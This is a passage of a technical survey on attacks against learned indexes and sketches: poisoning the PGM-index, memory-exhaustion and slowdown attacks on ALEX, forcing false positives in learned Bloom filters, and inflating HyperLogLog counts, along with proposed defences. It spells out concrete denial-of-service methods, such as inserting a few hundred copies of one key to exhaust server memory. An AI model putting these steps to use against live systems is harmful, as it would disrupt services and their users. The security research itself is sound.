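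The index kept its memory advantage on every dataset, although the advantage shrank a hundredfold on YCSB. The increases were also small in absolute terms. The YCSB index grew from about 10 kilobytes to 1.2 megabytes, and the largest increase in the table, on the Amazon data, was about 6 megabytes. The 80 million poison keys that caused that increase take up 640 megabytes at eight bytes each, so an attacker trying to exhaust a server's memory would do far more harm with the stored keys than with the extra segments. The attack matters more to someone who chose the index because it fits in a small cache or on a small device.

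### Other indexes and repeated keys

The same poison also enlarged other indexes built from line segments. FITing-Tree, an early design that arranges its segments in a B+-tree, grew by a factor of 1.25 to 18.5 on the real datasets. PGM++, a recent extension of the PGM-index, grew by a factor of 35,770 on YCSB. The factor is so large because the original index took only about 50 bytes. The poisoned one took 1.7 megabytes, still about a ninth of the size of a B+-tree. The attack doesn't transfer perfectly. On the OpenStreetMap cells, PGM++ grew more from random keys (2.0 times) than from PGM-Attack (1.1 times).

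ALEX grew by 99 times on YCSB and 129 times on uniformly random keys, while the B+-tree grew by only the 10 percent that the extra keys required. When ALEX loads a whole dataset at once, it checks how accurately a model fits each group of keys and may divide badly fitted groups among more nodes, so poison produces a larger tree. Earlier tests, which used poison designed for least-squares lines, had suggested that ALEX was fairly resistant to keys inserted before construction.

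The attack also works when keys repeat. The search engine Manticore uses the PGM-index for secondary indexes, which cover columns such as price or date where many rows may share a value. Sato and colleagues adapted PGM-Attack to insert many copies of one key at a time. With ε = 128 and 10 percent poison, the number of segments grew by 2.7 to 4.9 times on three real datasets with repeated keys and by 36 times on a synthetic one.

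### How much the attacker has to know

PGM-Attack assumes that the attacker knows ε, all the legitimate keys and when the index will be built.

Knowing ε is the easiest of these. The sample code that Ferragina and Vinciguerra publish with the index sets it to 128, and some operators presumably keep that value. A wrong guess weakens the attack but doesn't always defeat it. When the true value was 128 and the attacker assumed 16, 32 or 64, the YCSB index still grew by a factor of 23 to 54. On the Facebook IDs, a wrong guess reduced the growth factor from 1.46 to between 1.11 and 1.15, hardly more than the 1.10 achieved by inserting keys at random positions next to legitimate ones.

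An attacker may need to know less about the keys than the white-box setting assumes, at least when the keys are sparse. Suppose the attacker knows only their range and inserts runs of 258 consecutive integers at arbitrary places. With ε = 128, a line that covers a whole run must be so steep that it misses the legitimate keys on either side, which are typically billions away in the uniformly random dataset. Almost every run therefore forces the index to start at least one new segment. Twenty million poison keys make about 77,500 runs, so the index would need roughly that many segments, compared with the 83,700 that PGM-Attack produced with full knowledge. Sato and colleagues report no test of this attack, and it would work less well on data with few gaps or with a poor guess at ε. The estimate suggests that keeping the keys secret is weak protection for the regular, sparse data on which the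 index is most compact.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Sato and colleagues built every index from scratch on data that already contained the poison. The updatable version of the PGM-index puts new keys into its smaller arrays and rebuilds the largest one only when all the others are full. Filling them can take as many insertions as the largest array has keys, or very few if they are already nearly full. Until then, poison inserted after the index is built can't break up the segments that cover most of the legitimate keys.

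## Insertions that exhaust an updatable index

ALEX changes its structure as keys arrive, so an attacker with permission to insert can do damage immediately, whereas an attacker targeting a PGM-index has to wait for a rebuild. The worst attacks on ALEX exhaust the server's memory, and one of them takes only a few hundred insertions.

### How ALEX makes room for new keys

ALEX's leaves, called data nodes, contain gaps that normally keep insertions fast. But if a long stretch of a node's array has no gaps, a single insertion may have to shift up to half of it. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues let a node grow to 16 MB, enough for about a million 16-byte records.

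ALEX keeps gaps available by limiting each node's density, the share of its slots that hold keys. When an insertion would push a node's density above 80 percent, ALEX normally copies the keys into a larger array and fills 60 percent of it. A node with 800 keys in 1,000 slots would get about 1,330 slots.

A bigger array doesn't help much if the keys no longer lie near a straight line. ALEX therefore counts the search steps and shifts in each data node and uses the averages to estimate how long operations take. If the estimate for a full node is more than 50 percent above the one from when ALEX created it, ALEX compares three remedies and picks the one with the lowest estimated time. It can expand the node and fit a new line, split it sideways into two nodes at the same level that each cover half of its key range, or split it downwards, turning it into an internal node with two data nodes below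 it.

An internal node holds an array of pointers to its children, and the pointers divide its key range into equal parts. A child that covers a large part of the range has several pointers leading to it. When such a child splits sideways, each half takes over some of those pointers. If a child has only one pointer, ALEX doubles the parent's array by writing every pointer twice before splitting the child sideways.

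### How one crowded node can fill the memory

Suppose an internal node covers the keys from 0 to 64 billion and has four pointers, each to its own data node. An attacker inserts a few thousand consecutive keys just above zero. One line can't fit both this dense cluster and the sparse keys beyond it, so ALEX splits the first data node sideways at 8 billion. The whole cluster falls in the left half, which has the same problem over a smaller range, and further insertions there cause another split. The table shows what happens to the leftmost node, assuming that ALEX splits it sideways each time.

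| Splits so far | Range of the leftmost node | Data nodes | Pointers in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 16 billion | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 8 billion | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 billion | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 billion | 7 | 32 |
| 10 | 0 to 16 million | 14 | 4,096 |
| 19 | 0 to 31,000 | 23 | 2,097,152 |

After three splits, the three data nodes that the attacker never touched have eight pointers each and need only one. In ordinary use the spare pointers would soon be useful, because one doubling lets each of the other children split without a further doubling. The attacker's splits all happen in the same place, so each doubling provides for just one split.

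ALEX could avoid this waste by refitting the parent's model to the keys, which would give the crowded edge many pointers and the rest of the range a few. But that would move the boundaries between the children, so ALEX would have to move keys between data nodes and refit the models below. To avoid this work, ALEX never retrains the parent. When it doubles the array, it doubles the slope and intercept of the parent's line, which leaves every boundary where it was. Ding and colleagues keep the number of pointers a power of two for the same reason.

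With eight-byte pointers, the parent in the example reaches the 16 MB limit after 19 splits. The limit doesn't stop the attack, because ALEX can then split the crowded node downwards, which creates a new internal node that starts doubling its own array.

Schuster and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on an ALEX index loaded with 10 million keys. Their attacker knew only the rough range of the keys and inserted runs of consecutive keys within that range. The index grew to more than 100 GB in about two minutes, compared with about 10 GB under benign insertions. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, the index crashed after 14 seconds.

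Ding and colleagues prove a limit on how deep the tree needs to be, which depends on how crowded the densest part of the key range is. The proof assumes that data nodes split only after expanding to their maximum size. ALEX, however, splits a node whenever its cost estimates favour it, so a small cluster of keys can cause splits in a node far below its maximum size. The limit also applies to depth, not memory, and Ding and colleagues say that the analysis "does not reflect worst-case guarantees in practice".

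### Hundreds of copies of one key

Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng found a way to exhaust memory with much less effort. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* describes two attacks on ALEX's memory and one on its speed. The most effective of these attacks repeatedly inserts the same key.

ALEX stores copies of a key side by side, and the model predicts the same position for all of them. Inserting another copy therefore takes at least as many shifts as there are existing copies, and searches in that part of the array also get longer. Once a node's cost passes a threshold, ALEX classes this as catastrophic and forces a sideways split without evaluating the other remedies.

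A split divides the range of keys in half, so every copy of a key ends up in the same new node. ALEX reinserts the copies one at a time, which recreates the packed stretch and the high cost, triggering another split. Splitting can't separate identical keys, so a single insertion can set off splits that continue until memory runs out.

In one example, a data node covers the range from 10 to 20 and holds 200 copies of key 13. Inserting one more copy makes ALEX split the node, and the copies move to a node that covers 10 to 15. That node also splits, and further splits move the copies to nodes that cover 12.5 to 15, then 12.5 to 13.75, then 12.5 to 13.125. The parent's array doubles each time.

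Yang and colleagues loaded 10 million keys from each of four datasets on rented cloud machines with 64, 128, 256 and 384 GB of memory. They then compared their attack with the one by Schuster and colleagues, using the settings from the original experiment.

| Dataset | Copies of one key needed to exhaust memory | Result of inserting runs of consecutive keys |
|---|---|---|
| Map longitudes | 423 to 479 | 63 million keys exhausted 64 GB and 116 million exhausted 128 GB; 200 million used 244 GB on the larger machines |
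| Combined longitudes and latitudes | 428 to 441 | 2,069 keys exhausted every machine |
| YCSB | 653 to 692 | 1,024 keys exhausted every machine |
| Log-normal keys | 526 to 589 | 200 million keys used only 5 GB |

The number of copies needed hardly depends on how much memory the server has, because the earlier insertions only prepare the node for the insertion that starts the chain. On the machine with 256 GB, 472 copies of a longitude were enough. Memory use then rose by 0.84 GB a second, a rate at which the machine would run out in about five minutes. The rise was probably steady rather than exponential, because each array stops doubling at 16 MB.

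Consecutive keys are less reliable because they are all different, so a split may divide the run between two data nodes and lower the cost, as ALEX's designers intended. Yang and colleagues say the run must also land in the leftmost data node of a subtree, which an attacker who can't see the tree can achieve only by luck. This would explain why the same attack needed about a thousand keys on one dataset and failed with 200 million on another. Yang and colleagues were comparing a competitor's attack with their own, but the differences are far too large for tuning to explain.

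The attack with copies works in a black-box setting. The attacker needs to know only one key within the index's range, which could come from the attacker's own record, and nothing else about the data or the tree. The index must accept repeated keys, as an index on prices or dates has to, so the attack would fail on an index of account numbers, which would reject the second copy.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes*, say this attack is easy to prevent. The index could keep one copy of each key in the array and chain the others outside it with pointers. That would stop the splits, since the array would never hold a long run of equal keys. But it would not stop the attack by Schuster and colleagues, which uses no duplicate keys. Luo and colleagues therefore understate the problem when they describe algorithmic complexity attacks on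 ALEX as limited to duplicate insertions.

### Making the data nodes expand

The second attack on memory exploits the density limits. A node just under 80 percent full needs only one more key to expand, and the expansion creates a lot of empty space. The attacker tries to trigger as many large expansions as possible with a fixed number of keys.

Attacking the biggest nodes first may not be the best plan. Suppose the attacker has 100 keys to spend and the index has three nodes:

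| Node | Keys needed to make it expand | Empty slots afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 500 |
| B | 50 | 300 |
| C | 50 | 300 |

Starting with A gives 500 empty slots and leaves 10 keys, too few to trigger another expansion. Choosing B and C gives 600 empty slots. This is the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The weight is the number of keys, and the value is the empty space. Yang and colleagues use a version with several options for each node, so that the attacker can expand the same node more than once. The plan specifies only how many keys to send to each node, and the attacker can choose the keys at random within that node's range.

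An attacker who can't see the nodes has to guess their sizes. Yang and colleagues call an attacker gray-box if the attacker knows roughly how the keys are distributed but not the keys themselves. This attacker draws artificial keys from the estimated distribution, builds a substitute ALEX index from them, solves the knapsack problem for the substitute and inserts the resulting keys into the real index. A black-box attacker would first have to learn the distribution by querying the index, but Yang and colleagues only outline this step. Even their gray-box test favored the attacker, because they estimated the distribution from the original dataset.

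The memory experiments used indexes of 50 million to 150 million keys and compared each attack with the same number of legitimate insertions. The white-box attack increased memory use by 13 to 15 percent when attack keys were 1 percent of the total, and by up to 33 percent with more attack keys. The gray-box attack did almost as well in some tests on the regular YCSB keys but much worse on the map data, where the substitute index was a poor copy of the real one.

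The density limits explain why this attack has so little effect. For every 100 keys, a data node has 125 slots at 80 percent density and 167 at 60 percent, so an attacker who pushes every node from 80 to 60 percent increases the number of slots by about a third. An operator who already allows for that much variation would barely notice. Repeated sideways splits have no comparable limit, because they enlarge the pointer arrays, which the density limits don't cover.

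### Preventing the splits makes ALEX slow

A developer might try to stop the memory attacks by making ALEX expand a node in a catastrophic case instead of splitting it. Yang and colleagues built this version and then tested attacks meant to slow it down.

Each expansion copies all the keys in a node and refits its line. If the attacker keeps adding dense clusters to a node, no straight line fits its keys, so the refitted model is almost as bad as the old one and soon triggers another expansion. The white-box attacker finds the largest data node and inserts runs of 200 or 600 consecutive keys into the middle of its longest packed stretch. The gray-box attacker does the same with a substitute index and hopes that the substitute's largest node covers a similar range to the real index's largest node. The black-box attacker estimates only the lowest and highest keys and inserts the runs at random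 places between them.

Yang and colleagues loaded 10 million keys and sent 10 million requests. On workloads with equal numbers of reads and insertions, the white-box and gray-box attacks reduced throughput by a factor of 31 to 1,641 when attack keys made up 2.5 to 10 percent of all requests. The black-box attack was less consistent because its runs often fell across several small nodes. It worked best on the YCSB keys, which ALEX stores in a few large nodes. On those keys, it slowed a read-heavy workload by a factor of up to 11 with only 2 percent of requests being attack keys.

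The figure of 1,641 appears in the paper's abstract with no mention that it applies to the modified version. Ordinary ALEX slowed by a factor of 2.1 to 8.8 on the balanced workload and by up to 12 on the read-heavy one. These slowdowns are still severe, but they exclude the YCSB and log-normal keys, where the same insertions exhausted ALEX's memory before Yang and colleagues could measure its speed.

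When a node's keys don't fit a line, ALEX may therefore run out of memory if it splits the node, or spend most of its time copying keys and refitting models if it expands the node. The modified version expands before splitting, which is the first rule of the policy in Ding and colleagues' proof, so keeping the tree shallow would not by itself keep ALEX fast.

### Why poisoning ALEX in advance does less harm

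In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Allen Jue tested a static and a dynamic attack on the same code, using four datasets. The static attack added 5 to 20 percent of poison keys, chosen to raise a fitted line's squared error, before building the index. Lookups took between 0.86 and 1.03 times as long as before, which is mostly measurement noise. The dynamic attack inserted the poison keys into a clean index in batches, and Jue timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. These lookups became up to 2.8 times slower.

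When ALEX loads a whole dataset at once, it builds the index around all the keys, including the poisoned ones. Keys inserted later have to fit into boundaries and arrays that ALEX set before they arrived, and it corrects the structure one node at a time.

The way ALEX loads its data explains the weak effect of static poisoning better than its adaptation at run time, which Jue gives as part of the reason. The static test consisted only of lookups, and in the published design, ALEX restructures a data node only when an insertion fills it. The loading explanation also fits Sato and colleagues' finding that poison present before construction can make ALEX about 100 times larger, since ALEX uses extra nodes to keep its lookups fast.

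Luo and colleagues found a case that falls between the two kinds of attack. ALEX has a special method for keys, such as timestamps, that arrive in increasing order. If most insertions into the rightmost data node exceed its largest key, ALEX adds empty space at the node's right end, and it can extend the root to cover a wider range. Luo and colleagues put one key close to the maximum 64-bit value into the initial data. Every later key was then smaller than the largest stored key, so ALEX no longer detected the pattern. Lookup throughput fell in 75 percent of the tests, by more than half in over 20 percent of them, and by as much as 80 percent.

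They didn't present this as an attack, but inserting one key in advance would be a form of poisoning that takes very little effort. Tests that time lookups immediately after construction, as Jue's did, would miss it because the harm appears only when ordinary keys are inserted later. Kornaropoulos and colleagues would also have missed it in their study of RMIs, because they excluded outliers as too easy to detect.

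### How much skill the attacker needs

Jue's white-box attacker, like the one in the speed attack, looked for the largest data node and inserted keys beside its longest packed stretch. The black-box attacker chose keys at random from the whole range and ignored lookup times. The white-box attack reached a slightly higher peak, but by the end the random keys had often done at least as much damage.

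If random keys slow ALEX as much as carefully chosen ones, an attacker may need no inside knowledge. It would also suggest that much of the slowdown may come from any insertions that don't resemble the existing data, hostile or not. Jue acknowledges that organic growth or a data migration could put similar stress on the index.

The damage varied with the data and was worst on log-normal keys and Wikipedia timestamps, where the inserted keys landed among most of the legitimate ones. On Facebook user IDs, the inserted keys looked widely spread by value, but nearly all of them fell within a narrow band of the sorted order. The attack therefore affected only a small region of the index that most lookups never reached. An attacker who knows only the lowest and highest keys may not be able to tell these situations apart.

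The slowdowns in Jue's experiments were much smaller than the factor of 12 that Yang and colleagues measured on ordinary ALEX. One likely reason is that Jue timed only lookups, while the earlier experiment also timed insertions, which include the time ALEX spends copying and restructuring. Jue's indexes were also smaller, with at most a million keys before the attack instead of 10 million.

### Ordinary workloads that cause similar failures

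Luo and colleagues tested ALEX and other updatable indexes on 124 combinations of datasets and loading conditions, none of them designed to cause harm. They varied how many of the 200 million keys were present at the start, whether those keys were a random sample or the smallest ones, and whether the rest were inserted in sorted or random order.

The gap between an index's best and worst lookup throughput on a dataset, as a share of its throughput on a standard workload, reached 84 percent for ALEX but only 10 percent for a B+-tree. On consecutive integers, which should suit a learned index perfectly, ALEX was 3.1 times faster after random insertions than after sorted ones. On a set of tweet IDs, sorted insertions caused about 272,000 changes to ALEX's structure, 500 times as many as random insertions, and lookups were still 49 percent slower. A user who controls only the order of their insertions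 could choose the slower order.

The tests also produced a runaway chain of splits without any attacker. In one test on Facebook IDs, ALEX used about six times its usual memory because it had created around 100 million empty data nodes. A few IDs in the dataset are near the maximum 64-bit value, but almost all the others are below about 100 billion. If ALEX starts with the full range and keeps halving it, a boundary falls among the ordinary IDs only after about 27 splits. Luo and colleagues infer that this happened, and their explanation matches the mechanism behind the memory attacks. The keys in this test were all different, which is further evidence that handling duplicates separately would not solve the whole problem.

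In a shared database, restructuring caused by one user can also delay other users. Luo and colleagues tested a multithreaded version of ALEX. With 16 threads inserting sorted Facebook IDs, it completed 1.3 million insertions a second, while the B+-tree completed at least 17 million on every workload. The threads had to wait while ALEX rebuilt large nodes. This version also failed to complete 68 of the 124 tests, eight of them because threads permanently blocked one another. An attacker might be able to trigger such failures deliberately, though no one has reported trying.

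### Whether other updatable indexes share the weakness

Other updatable indexes make room for new keys in different ways, so their worst results differ. The figures below come from single-threaded tests by Luo and colleagues, who left out the PGM-index because earlier studies had found it slower than its competitors.

| Index | What happens to new keys | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| ALEX | Go into gaps; full nodes expand or split | Lookups up to 35 percent slower than a conventional radix tree; about six times normal memory use in one test |
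| LIPP | Go into a new child node if their predicted slot is taken | Insertions 74 percent slower than a B+-tree; memory up to 10 times the size of the data |
| DyTIS | Go into a tree with a fixed height of three levels | About 1,500 insertions a second, against 1.3 million for a B+-tree |
| PGM-index | Go into small sorted arrays that the index later merges | Not tested |

LIPP avoids shifting keys, but it can grow a deep and lopsided tree. When Luo and colleagues loaded the smallest 2 million tweet IDs and then inserted the other 198 million in order, all the new keys went to the rightmost part of the root. LIPP didn't correct this, because it avoids the work of rebuilding very large nodes. An attacker who can insert ever larger keys might be able to cause the same problem. Most of LIPP's excess memory consisted of empty slots reserved for keys that were never inserted.

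DyTIS has the opposite trade-off. Its fixed height keeps lookups fairly steady, but it has to restructure constantly to maintain that height. It failed to complete 42 of the 124 tests, often because the insertions exceeded the 30-minute limit.

The PGM-index should be the hardest of these to exhaust. It refits its segments each time it merges arrays, and every segment in a large array covers at least about 2ε keys, so distinct keys can't set off a chain of splits like the one in ALEX. However, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out that its range queries are very slow because each one has to search several separate trees. They make a similar criticism of LIPP, whose scattered nodes suit searches for single keys better than range queries.

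The conventional design keeps its advantage when the index is stored on disk. *Updatable Learned Indexes Meet Disk-Resident DBMS* (2023) compared a B+-tree with disk versions of ALEX, LIPP, the PGM-index and FITing-Tree. In most tests the B+-tree had a much lower and steadier 99th-percentile delay, the time that the slowest 1 percent of operations exceed.

All of this evidence about other indexes comes from ordinary workloads. Yang and colleagues targeted ALEX because it had performed well in earlier comparisons, and Jue cautions that the results for ALEX would have to be tested separately on each of the other indexes. The designs of those indexes rule out some of ALEX's failures, but nobody has yet searched their insertion rules for the most damaging keys, as researchers have done with ALEX.

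## Forcing false positives in learned Bloom filters

The attacks on ALEX require permission to insert keys, but anyone who can send lookups may be able to attack a learned Bloom filter. The attacker looks for false positives, each of which makes the database do a needless read from slow storage. Ordinary Bloom filters have this weakness too. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) cites work showing that crafted false positives can slow lookups up to eightfold in Meta's RocksDB storage engine and up to twofold in Google's LevelDB. The classifier in a learned Bloom filter makes keys that trigger false positives much easier to find.

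Almashaqbeh and colleagues report that the games platform Roblox used learned filters in production and cut the cost of some of its large data-processing queries by 25 percent. Outsiders may be unable to query those filters, though.

### Where the false positives come from

An absent key can become a false positive in two ways: the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, reaches the threshold, or the backup filter accepts the key. Let Fc be the share of absent keys that the classifier wrongly accepts, and Fb the share of the remaining ones that the backup filter wrongly accepts. The overall false-positive rate is

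F = Fc + (1 − Fc) · Fb.

Suppose Fc and Fb are both 0.5 percent and users look up 100,000 absent keys. The classifier accepts 500 of them. The other 99,500 go to the backup filter, which accepts about 498, so F is just under 1 percent. Raising the threshold would lower Fc but leave more stored keys for the backup filter, which would need more memory to keep Fb low.

Fb is more reliable than Fc. The backup filter's hash functions scatter keys at random, so Fb is about the same for any absent keys chosen without knowledge of those functions. Fc is only an average over the absent keys that the designer tested. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) concludes that a learned filter has no well-defined false-positive rate until someone specifies the queries. If an attacker finds a kind of absent key that the classifier accepts 92 percent of the time, F rises to at least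 92 percent for those keys. A more accurate backup filter would not prevent the classifier's false positives, because keys that the classifier accepts never reach the backup filter.

### A filter on both sides of the classifier

In 2018 Michael Mitzenmacher proposed a variant called the sandwiched learned Bloom filter, which puts another ordinary filter in front of the classifier. This initial filter holds every stored key and rejects most absent ones straight away. If its false-positive rate is Fi, the overall rate becomes

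F = Fi · (Fc + (1 − Fc) · Fb).

With Fi at 10 percent and the other two rates at 5 percent, F is again just under 1 percent.

This design is meant to save memory, but it also limits attacks on the classifier. The initial filter's hash functions don't depend on what a key looks like, so the filter rejects about nine in ten keys that would fool the classifier. Keys that the classifier accepts 92 percent of the time would get through the whole filter about 9 percent of the time. That is still more than nine times the intended rate, and an attacker who tests keys and keeps the successful ones would need only about 11 tests per false positive.

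### Changing an address that the filter already flags

*Learned Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Reviriego, Hernández and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of attacks on learned Bloom filters. Its filter flagged malicious web addresses, using a dataset of 485,730 addresses, about 80,000 of them malicious. A random forest scored each address from 17 features, such as the number of digits, the length of the host name and whether the address contained "https".

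With a threshold of 0.86, the forest recognised 82 percent of the malicious addresses, and the backup filter held the other 14,065. Together they took about 768,000 bits. An ordinary filter of that size had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for the learned one. The backup filter had 44 bits per key, which by the standard formula gives it a false-positive rate below one in a billion, so almost all the learned filter's false positives came from the forest.

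The black-box attacker doesn't know the model, the threshold or the hash functions. They only need to see whether the filter flags an address, perhaps because the system blocks or delays flagged requests. The attacker tries addresses until the filter flags one, then makes small changes to that address and tests the results.

Reviriego and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, each time swapping two random characters in a flagged address. The filter flagged the changed address in 92 percent of cases, and in 99.3 percent when they lowered the threshold to 0.58. An attacker could collect 1,000 false positives with about 1,100 tests after finding the first flagged address. Finding the same number by trial and error in the ordinary filter would take about 100,000 tests, which an operator might well notice.

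Swapping two characters in an address usually leaves its features unchanged, so the random forest gives it exactly the same score. A swap can't change how many digits or dots the address contains, and a swap within the path normally doesn't change any of the lengths either. Reviriego and colleagues argue instead that a small change to an address should change its score only slightly because machine-learning models are continuous functions, but a random forest's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. A classifier that read the address character by character might be harder to fool by swapping characters.

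Almost all the starting addresses were malicious, and some operators might want to block close variants of a malicious address. But the attack also worked when starting from harmless addresses that the filter had wrongly flagged, with 78 percent of the changed addresses flagged too.

The white-box attacker knows the model and can look for its most influential features, which in this forest were the presence of "http", "https" and "www". Reviriego and colleagues took 1,000 harmless addresses that had all three and set those features to zero. This turned 99.2 percent of them into false positives at the lower threshold, but only 7.5 percent at the higher one. At the higher threshold, changing an already flagged address was much more effective than this attack, even though it required no knowledge of the model.

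Someone who can influence the training data can also attack the filter by poisoning that data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Learned Bloom Filters for Malicious URL Detection* (2025) reports experiments in which poisoned data made learned filters misidentify real web addresses. It also proposes a modified filter, the Defensive Learned Bloom Filter, to reduce the effect.

### Switching to an ordinary filter

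The operator of an ordinary Bloom filter can respond to an attack by rebuilding it with new hash functions, which makes the attacker's known false positives useless. Retraining a learned filter's classifier is less effective, because a new model fitted to the same data would probably make similar mistakes.

Reviriego and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of lookups that come back positive. Most normal lookups are for absent keys, so a sudden rise would suggest an attack, and the system could then switch to an ordinary filter. They concede that this may be impossible or inefficient in practice. In their example, the ordinary filter is as large as the learned one, so keeping it ready would double the memory. Building it only when needed would require the full list of stored keys, which a database has but a web browser using the filter may not. An attacker could also trigger the switch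 on purpose, which would raise the false-positive rate for ordinary users from 0.15 percent to 1 percent.

Their other suggestion is a second backup filter that checks the keys scoring above the threshold. They tested neither defence, but later researchers turned the second backup filter into a design with a proof of security.

### A game for filters under attack

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, defined what it would mean for an ordinary filter to withstand an attacker who learns from its answers. The usual analysis assumes that somebody fixes a query first and the filter then picks its hash functions at random. An attacker who has already seen some answers breaks that assumption. Naor and Yogev replaced it with a game:

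1. The adversary chooses a set of *n* keys.
2. The system builds a filter for the set, using randomness that the adversary can't see.
3. The adversary sends up to *t* queries, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers.
4. The adversary names a key that is not in the set and was not among the queries.

The adversary wins if the filter reports that key as present. A filter is resilient if no adversary can win with probability above its stated error rate, ε. The last key has to be fresh because anyone could otherwise win by repeating a false positive they had already found. An attacker may also need a steady supply of new false positives in practice. In a web cache, for example, each one works only once because the cache stores the page after fetching it.

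In the filter studied by Reviriego and colleagues, an adversary who has found one flagged address can change it slightly and get a false positive about nine times in ten, although the filter's false positive rate is 0.15 percent.

Naor and Yogev proved that whether any compact filter can be resilient depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. If they didn't, an adversary could take the answers seen so far, work backwards to a filter that would have given the same answers, and use it to predict false positives in the real one. The only safe filter would then be one that used as much memory as storing the set exactly. (This holds for an adversary with limited computing time. Against one with unlimited computing power but only *t* queries, Naor and Yogev give a filter whose memory grows in proportion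 to *t*.)

If one-way functions do exist, the system can protect the filter by scrambling every key with a secret permutation before storing it or looking it up. To someone without the secret, the scrambled keys look random, so earlier answers give no useful information about a new key. This adds one scrambling operation per lookup and requires memory for the secret, typically 128 bits for the whole filter. Naor and Yogev used the encryption instructions built into most modern processors and report that their filter was essentially as fast as an insecure one. A sorted index can't use this defense, because scrambling would destroy the order of its keys.

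### Making the classifier choose a filter

Scrambling the keys in the backup filter doesn't secure a learned filter, because the classifier can still accept a key without consulting the backup. Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore extended the game to cover the classifier. In their strongest version, the adversary can also build filters and train models on sets it chooses, and so learn how the model behaves, but it can't see the secret keys. In a milder version, the adversary chooses only a fraction of the queries and the rest are random, as they might be when attackers and ordinary users share a database.

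Their main design, PRP-LBF, never lets the classifier accept a key by itself. The classifier only decides which of two filters to use. Filter A holds the stored keys that score above the threshold, and filter B holds the others. Each scrambles its keys with its own secret permutation. If FA and FB are their false-positive rates, the overall rate for ordinary lookups is

F = Fc · FA + (1 − Fc) · FB.

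The classifier still helps because it sends few ordinary lookups for absent keys to filter A, so filter A can be small and inaccurate. If Fc is 1 percent, FA is 10 percent and FB is 0.5 percent, the overall false positive rate is about 0.6 percent.

An attacker who can fool the classifier can send every lookup to filter A, but only 10 percent of those lookups will produce false positives. Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that no practical adversary can force a false positive rate noticeably higher than that of the worse filter, even by choosing the training data. But this limit may be much higher than the rate ordinary users see, because the uneven design that saves memory also gives the attacker a weaker filter to target.

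The construction in the proof adds a second filter as large as the original backup, plus 256 bits for the two secrets. These additions would increase the memory of Reviriego and colleagues' filter by 81 percent. A real design could divide up the existing memory instead, but this would produce more false positives.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues calculated that, with 1.7 million malicious addresses and 2 megabytes of memory, PRP-LBF has a lower false-positive rate than an ordinary filter with a secret permutation as long as attackers send less than about half the lookups.

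The settings they give don't seem to support this. By their formula, an ordinary filter of that size has a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. PRP-LBF spends half its memory on the model and divides the rest equally between two filters, which hold the same 1.7 million keys between them, so their false-positive rates must average at least 9 percent. If attackers sent half the lookups and divided them equally between the two filters, as the calculation assumes, those lookups alone would bring the overall rate above 4 percent. On these figures, PRP-LBF would lose its advantage once attackers sent about a tenth of the lookups, or fewer.

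Tests of working filters supported the design better, but only for ordinary lookups. On a set of 223,000 malicious addresses, the secure learned filters nearly always had fewer false positives than secure ordinary filters using the same memory. The tests did not measure speed. Each lookup must run the model and then scramble the key, and the model is likely to be the slower step unless it is very simple. The designs also assume that the set never changes, so a database that inserted new keys would have to rebuild the filter.

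### Attackers who can decline to guess

In the original game, the adversary always has to name a key. Bet-or-pass, a later version by Moni Naor and Noa Oved, lets the adversary decline. A correct guess gains 1/ε points and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε). With ε at 1 percent, the gain is 100 and the loss about 1.01, so random guessing averages zero. The adversary can expect a positive score only by recognising when a guess is unusually likely to succeed. This is a harder test for the filter, since a design might be safe on average but occasionally end up in a state where almost any guess works.

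Almashaqbeh and colleagues designed a second filter, Cuckoo-LBF, to pass this test. It also uses a classifier to choose between two filters, but these store a short secret code for each key in one of two possible table cells. Cuckoo-LBF is proven secure for bet-or-pass but not for the strongest version of the original game, while PRP-LBF is proven secure for that version but not for bet-or-pass. In the tests, the program skipped any key that it couldn't fit into the tables after 5,000 attempts. The filter may report a skipped key as absent, so a query could miss a stored record, which is much worse for a database than a wasted read.

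*Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) proves that a standard Bloom filter protected by a secret pseudorandom function fails bet-or-pass in all practical cases. PRP-LBF uses a closely related filter, so it may also fail.

The same paper also addresses the privacy risk that someone who obtains a copy of a Bloom filter can often work out which keys it holds by testing likely candidates. Tirmazi gives the first Bloom filters with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result only slightly. The designs adapt randomised response, a survey method in which chance determines some of the answers so that no single answer proves anything about the respondent. Some of the designs also work for learned filters. The paper lists ten open problems in this area and leaves seven for others to solve.

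### Sketches that use no machine learning

Sketches are small summaries that estimate counts without storing every item. Most don't use machine learning, but attackers can still mislead them.

HyperLogLog, a widely used sketch, estimates how many different items it has received, such as the number of separate visitors to a website. It hashes each item to one of several thousand small registers. A second hash gives the item a string of random bits, and the register records the longest run of leading zeros it has received. A run of ten zeros turns up about once in 1,000 items, so finding one suggests the register has received about 1,000 items. HyperLogLog combines all the registers into one estimate.

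Only the items that set the registers' final values affect a HyperLogLog sketch's estimate of how many distinct items it has seen. In *HyperLogLog (HLL) Security*, Reviriego, Adell and Ting (2020) used this to make a small set of items look like a large one. Their attacker has a private copy of the sketch with the same hash functions, inserts many items into it and keeps those that raise the estimate. The attacker then makes further passes to remove items that later items made unnecessary. In Presto, a system for querying large datasets, they found 4,134 items that produced an estimate of 98,723. The attack also worked in the Redis database. A dishonest website could use such a set to inflate its visitor numbers.

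Adding a secret random value to each sketch's hash functions would stop this attack, but then the sketches could no longer be merged, for instance to turn daily visitor counts into a weekly one. Reviriego, Adell and Ting recommend keeping a second, secret sketch and comparing the two estimates. This detects the attack but doesn't prevent it, and it takes more memory.

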